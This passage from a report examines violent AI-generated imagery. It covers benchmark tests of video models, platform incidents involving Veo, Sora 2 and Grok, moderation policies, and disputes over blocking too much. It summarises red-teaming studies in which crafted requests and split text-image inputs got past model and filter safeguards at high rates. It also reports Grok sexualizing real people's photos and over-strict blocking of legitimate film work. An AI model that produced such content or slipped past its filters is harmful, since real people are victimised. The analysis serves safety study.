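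*SafeGen-Bench* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested video models that take a starting image and a written instruction. It used 392 hand-checked pairs, about 40 in each of ten categories. GPT-4o scored each clip for unsafety based on several frames. Another AI model scored quality, which here mostly means how well the clip followed the instruction.

| Model | Unsafety score, violence | Quality score, violence |
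|---|---|---|
| CogVideoX (open) | 64.7 | 54.2 |
| Open-Sora-Plan (open) | 50.4 | 62.6 |
| I2VGen-XL (open) | 46.1 | 45.3 |
| Runway Gen-3 Turbo (commercial) | 16.2 | 23.2 |
| Kling 1.0 (commercial) | 15.0 | 30.7 |

These are scores, so 64.7 does not mean that 64.7% of the clips were violent. The two commercial models, which date from 2024, look far safer, and both reject some requests. But each also had its lowest quality score in the violence category. Ma and colleagues attribute Gen-3 Turbo's safety partly to its difficulty in following instructions, and they found that it struggled even with a harmless request for a person dancing.

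The researchers also tried two existing filters on the inputs, one for the text and one for the starting image. Both did fairly well on self-harm, privacy and sexual content. In the other seven categories, which include violence, the failure rate was 80%. Each filter checked only half of the request, and in many text-image pairs neither half was harmful by itself.

Newer commercial models did no better in a harder test. *VPA-Guard* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested four of them with 452 requests designed to produce unsafe clips in violence and six other categories. The requests' reported success rates were 100.0% for Wan 2.7, 99.6% for Kling 2.6, 81.2% for Hailuo 2.3 and 74.8% for Google's Veo 3.1.

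These rates overstate how often the models produced clearly harmful video. An AI grader scored each result from 0 for a refusal to 5 for extreme harm, with 3 or higher marking a clear breach of the rules. The average success rate was 88.9%. If every success had scored at least 3, the average score would have been at least 2.67, but it was only 2.14. Many successes must therefore have been clips that the grader considered safe or borderline. Wan's 100% probably means that Wan never refused, which is still bad, but not that every clip was harmful.

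The result also depended on how the requests were worded. When the researchers rewrote the text of a small subset, Kling's success rate was 26.7% and Veo's was 15.0%. The result is also less certain because the automated grader's harm scores correlated with those of human experts at 0.954 for written prompts but only 0.546 for finished videos. Sun and colleagues suggest that harm is hard to grade automatically when it emerges gradually over a clip.

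The proposed defence compares each request with known attacks and warns the video model about similar ones. It lowered the attacks' success rates to between 42.2% and 61.2%, so roughly half of the unsafe requests were still not refused. The defence also caused the models to refuse between four and seven of 45 harmless requests.

### From test prompts to ordinary use

These rates do not measure the chance that an ordinary user will see a violent image. OpenAI warns that its prompts do not represent normal traffic, and the system cards do not give the share of real requests that resemble them. If one request in a thousand were like the April prompts, and 0.9% of those led to a violative image, there would be about nine such images per million requests. At one in a hundred, there would be about 90. Neither figure would include violence that a model adds to an innocent request, which tests with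 only adversarial prompts cannot measure. *Unsafe Diffusion* did test harmless captions, but only on models that are now obsolete.

Errors by the automated grader matter most when escapes are rare. In the April test of standard mode, the grader passed 2,427 images as acceptable. If it had been wrong about 1% of them, another 24 images would have been violative, and if the filters had missed those too, escapes would have nearly doubled, from 27 to 51. Repeating the judgement ten times reduces random mistakes but does little about consistent ones. If the grader and the output filter both miss the same kind of violative image, the test will record those images as safe.

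Like the definitions compared earlier, the tests also differ in what they count as violence. Ma and colleagues combine it with extremism, which OpenAI reports separately. Sun and colleagues put severe injuries and corpses in a category called "Self-Harm and Harmful Scenes", even if the picture does not show who caused the harm, so a generated image of a mutilated body might not count as violence.

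## Violent AI images in public and how platforms respond

Two companies can usually stop a violent clip before the public sees it. The company that runs the model has the prompt, the account that sent it and that account's other requests. The company that runs the platform where the clip is posted can see its title, the rest of the channel and any complaints from viewers, but ordinarily not the prompt. Sometimes one company runs both and could in principle use all of this information.

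Public cases can show what kind of material reached the public, what made the company act, and sometimes how many people watched it. They do not give a failure rate to compare with the test results, because journalists and campaigners look for failures, and a video that a platform removes within an hour rarely becomes a story.

### Companies that run both the model and the platform

The technology news site 404 Media reported in *AI-Generated YouTube Channel Uploaded Nothing But Videos of Women Being Shot* that a channel opened on June 20, 2025 had posted 27 generated videos of shootings, which drew more than 175,000 views in total. A watermark in the corner showed that the videos were made with Veo, a video model from Google, which also owns YouTube. YouTube removed the channel after 404 Media asked for comment.

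Google did not need subtle judgement to catch the videos on the channel "Woman Shot A.I". Veo had repeatedly generated much the same scene, and the subject was clear from the channel's name and, according to The Independent, from several video titles. Landymore reports in *YouTube Removes Disturbing AI Slop YouTube Channel* that the channel had nearly 1,200 subscribers. That is a small following for YouTube, which may help explain why the channel lasted.

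Generated video does not fit neatly into YouTube's rules. The *Violent or graphic content policies* take into account how long the violence lasts, whether the video or its description tells viewers that the scene is fictional, and whether dramatized violence uses real actors or animation. A photorealistic generated person is neither. A watermark and a name ending in "A.I" might count in a channel's favour, as signs that nobody was really hurt. The removal does not show how YouTube weighs these factors, since a platform can close a channel on other grounds.

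OpenAI had a similar double role with Sora 2, which it offered through an app where users could also watch other people's clips. The campaign group Ekō set up teenage accounts to test the app. Its report *OpenAI’s Sora 2 exposes teens to violent, racist, and harmful content* (2025) says the accounts generated 22 harmful videos from basic prompts, including role-plays of school shootings. Within minutes of sign-up, the app also recommended violent animations, along with racist and antisemitic clips.

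Ekō wanted regulators to intervene, so it had good reason to pick striking examples. Some of the 22 videos concerned drugs or self-harm, and a count of successful attempts does not show how often attempts succeed. The result is compatible with OpenAI's finding that its checks blocked about 95% of unsafe violent clips. Ekō acknowledges that OpenAI tightened moderation quickly after the launch. Its most interesting finding may be that some videos portrayed Black boys as armed or aggressive when the prompt had not mentioned race. The model added that stereotype, much as an image model can add wounds that nobody requested.

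Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company, posts images directly on X, Musk's social network. In late December 2025, users began sending it large numbers of requests to undress or sexualize people in real photographs. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reported at least 1.8 million sexualized images of women, based on separate estimates by The New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate.

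AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) examined a sample of more than 20,000 Grok images. It found that 53% contained people in minimal attire, 81% of whom appeared to be women. It also found Nazi and Islamic State material. These percentages measure sexualization, so they can't be used to estimate how much of Grok's output was violent.

The company's response is still relevant to violence, because a safeguard on one way of using a model does little if users can easily switch to another. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that by mid-January the share of images with people in minimal attire had fallen below 10%, which suggested new safeguards on X, though a change in what people requested could explain part of the fall. But Grok's own website and app could still produce far more explicit images, including full nudity.

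### Clips that move to another company's platform

404 Media's *OpenAI’s Sora 2 Floods Social Media With Videos of Women Being Strangled* describes accounts on X and TikTok that specialized in strangulation videos. One account had posted dozens since mid-October. OpenAI could have refused to generate the videos, but once users had posted them, only X and TikTok could remove them from their sites. Neither platform would ordinarily have the prompts, but the titles 404 Media quoted left little doubt about what the videos showed.

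A clip of someone being strangled may show no blood, so a filter that looks for gore could miss it. Lee and colleagues would class such a clip as interpersonal harm, one of the weak areas in their test of image output.

404 Media's *Do You Like These AI Images of Dying, Mutilated Children?* describes how Facebook's recommendation system put AI-generated gore into people's feeds in 2024, even if they didn't follow the pages that posted it. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Facebook's owner, Meta, had just told investors that this system supplied about 30% of the posts in the feed. Boing Boing (2024) points out that people who angrily criticized the posts also helped to spread them. It quotes 404 Media as saying that the news site had repeatedly sent Facebook examples of AI spam and that, to the reporter's knowledge, Facebook had not acted on any of them.

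The problem persisted two years later. In *Meta Is Allowing Horrifying AI-Generated Videos of Adults Beating Children*, an investigation for the news site Futurism, Christian (2026) found a huge number of Facebook accounts posting AI videos of violent abuse of babies and young children. He concluded that Meta was barely removing them. His conclusion does not depend on which model made the videos, because Meta could remove them regardless.

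Meta's handling of a different kind of abuse video suggests that detection is only part of the problem. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta Is Refusing to Remove AI-Generated Videos of Coaches*, reported that users had complained about sexualized videos of coaches touching young athletes. Meta answered that the videos broke no rules, then reversed its decision when Futurism followed up. Users had already reported the videos, so a better classifier would not have helped unless Meta also judged the videos differently.

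Some of this material is probably made for money. *How spammers and scammers leverage AI-generated images on Facebook for audience growth* (2024) found that the people behind such images seemed to want profit or clout and had no evident ideological aim. The study covers AI spam generally, so it doesn't show why anyone makes videos of child abuse. If the motive is the same, Meta could reduce the supply by withholding payments and recommendations, even if some videos escaped its filters.

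According to Futurism, YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, has called combating "slop" (mass-produced AI content of little value) a top priority. Less slop would not necessarily mean less gore, since a carefully made video can be just as violent as a mass-produced one.

### What the written rules allow

The March 6, 2026 version of Runway's *Usage Policy* bans graphic violence and gore, including dismemberment, beheadings, mutilation, and exposed organs, bone or muscle. It also bans depictions of child abuse and animal abuse, and applies a stricter standard to potentially harmful content whenever a child appears. The section on violence has no exception for fiction, medicine or education. Read literally, it would allow the bloodless sword fight from this report's first section but forbid a realistic surgical picture with an exposed organ.

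In November, Runway clarified its position on fiction. According to gen-ai.news' *Closing the Gap Between Policy and Practice* (2026), the update allows sword fights, gunfights and horror if the content is not designed to cause real-world harm. The March policy had never clearly banned sword fights, so for many scenes the update mostly brought the wording closer to what Runway's systems already allowed.

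The summary is less clear about whether gore is allowed when the context calls for it, as in a film's hospital scene. It gives "graphic gore without context" as an example of what remains off limits, while the March policy banned gore whatever the context. The summary also describes the hard limits as unchanged, so Runway probably did not mean to relax that ban.

Runway also added a way for users to report moderation errors, including both acceptable content that the system blocked and harmful content that it let through. The March policy already offered an email address for appeals, but only for people who thought Runway had wrongly suspended their accounts. Under the new procedure, a film-maker can also report that a single shot was wrongly blocked.

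Adobe defines gore by degree:

- Graphic gore has extensive blood, wounds, internal organs or mutilated body parts, and looks somewhat realistic, whether or not the scene is fictional.
- Moderate gore has large amounts of blood on bodies and clothing, or surface wounds.
- Mild gore has very little blood and no dead bodies.

Adobe says that context can significantly change the evaluation. It considers, for example, whether the image is fine art, photography or video, whether it is educational, and what situation it shows. The surgical picture might count as graphic gore by its contents and still be acceptable for teaching. The scale has at least one gap, because a single dead body with no visible wound is too severe for mild gore but does not obviously fit either of the other grades.

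OpenAI's position is harder to state. The company dropped the separate category for depictions of violence from its usage policies in 2024, but it still counts some violent images as violations in its 2026 system cards. An artist can't tell from the percentages in those cards how severe an injury can be before the filter blocks the image.

### The dispute over blocking too much

Film-makers object more to unpredictable limits than to limits themselves. According to gen-ai.news, Runway's update appeared to address frustration among creators who found its moderation inconsistent or too strict for legitimate genre work. A studio cannot easily plan a production around a tool without knowing which shots the tool will block. Runway's *Building new worlds responsibly* states that the company aims to prevent "inherently harmful" content while preserving creative freedom.

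How often this happens is uncertain. If Sora 2's checks blocked harmless fight scenes as often as they blocked harmless clips in OpenAI's test, they would block about three of a director's 100 acceptable clips. But the errors might well cluster, because a filter that mistakes stage blood for a real wound will probably do so in every shot of the scene. It would then block that whole scene and nothing else in the film.

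Users' complaints do little to show how often filters block legitimate pictures of violence. In *Error one or more words violate our user guidelines?*, Incorporated Etincelles (2025) protested on Adobe's forum that a few poetic lines about dreams had triggered a warning, though nothing in them was violent. A paying customer would understandably be angry, but this is only one refusal.

Automated moderation on platforms also makes mistakes, which can affect recordings of real events. In *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, York and McSherry (2026) cite what they call a "jarring" statistic from leaked Meta documents about errors in the company's detection of terrorist content. They want companies to be more accountable for such systems. A platform that filtered blood more strictly in response to AI gore would also risk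 removing real footage of wars and attacks, a risk that model providers avoid because they block only generated images.

Of the complaints critics make about lax moderation, the harassment of real people is the best documented, although the figures come from sexualized images. AI Forensics' policy brief reports that 95% of the posts mentioning Grok in its sample were replies to other people's posts, and that 83% of the people making requests appeared to be male. Users were asking for sexualized versions of women's photographs without the women's consent, which wrongs the women whatever effect the pictures have on anyone else. A generated picture of a colleague's corpse would raise the same objection even if it contained no blood, so Runway's separate bans on harassment and on using people's images without permission matter as much as its ban on gore.

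Ekō's test is good evidence that teenagers could encounter violent videos, but it does not measure how the videos affected them. The YouTube channel's 175,000 views don't measure this either, since they could include people who enjoyed the videos, people who were horrified and people who left after two seconds. Clare McGlynn, a law professor at Durham University and an expert on violence against women, strongly criticized the channel in The Independent, which reported growing concern that such videos fuel misogynistic abuse. Her expertise gives the concern some weight, but the investigations of YouTube and Sora studied the content rather than its viewers. Researchers would have to study viewers to find out whether the videos make them more hostile to women.

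Film-makers and critics are often talking about different things. A director may want one shooting in a thriller, while McGlynn was objecting to a channel that showed nothing else. A filter that judges each clip separately may be unable to tell them apart, because the clips can look alike. The account's history is more informative. Google could have noticed somebody repeatedly generating the same kind of killing, and YouTube could have looked at the channel as a whole, without either adopting a stricter rule on gore. But this means monitoring what people make over time, and a horror director may also generate the same death 27 times while trying to get it right.

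### Law

European law can apply to both the model and the platform. AI Forensics' policy brief considers Grok under the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, and the EU's AI Act, which regulates AI systems. The group also sent French regulators and Point de Contact generated images of people who appeared to be minors. Point de Contact is a French organization with "trusted flagger" status under the Digital Services Act, so platforms must give its reports priority.

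AI Forensics described the Nazi and Islamic State images as illegal too. In these examples, the legal objection is to extremist propaganda or the sexualization of apparent minors, and neither depends on how bloody the image is. An image of a fictional adult with fictional injuries may involve neither, and its legality depends on the country and on how someone uses it, such as sending it to another person as a threat.
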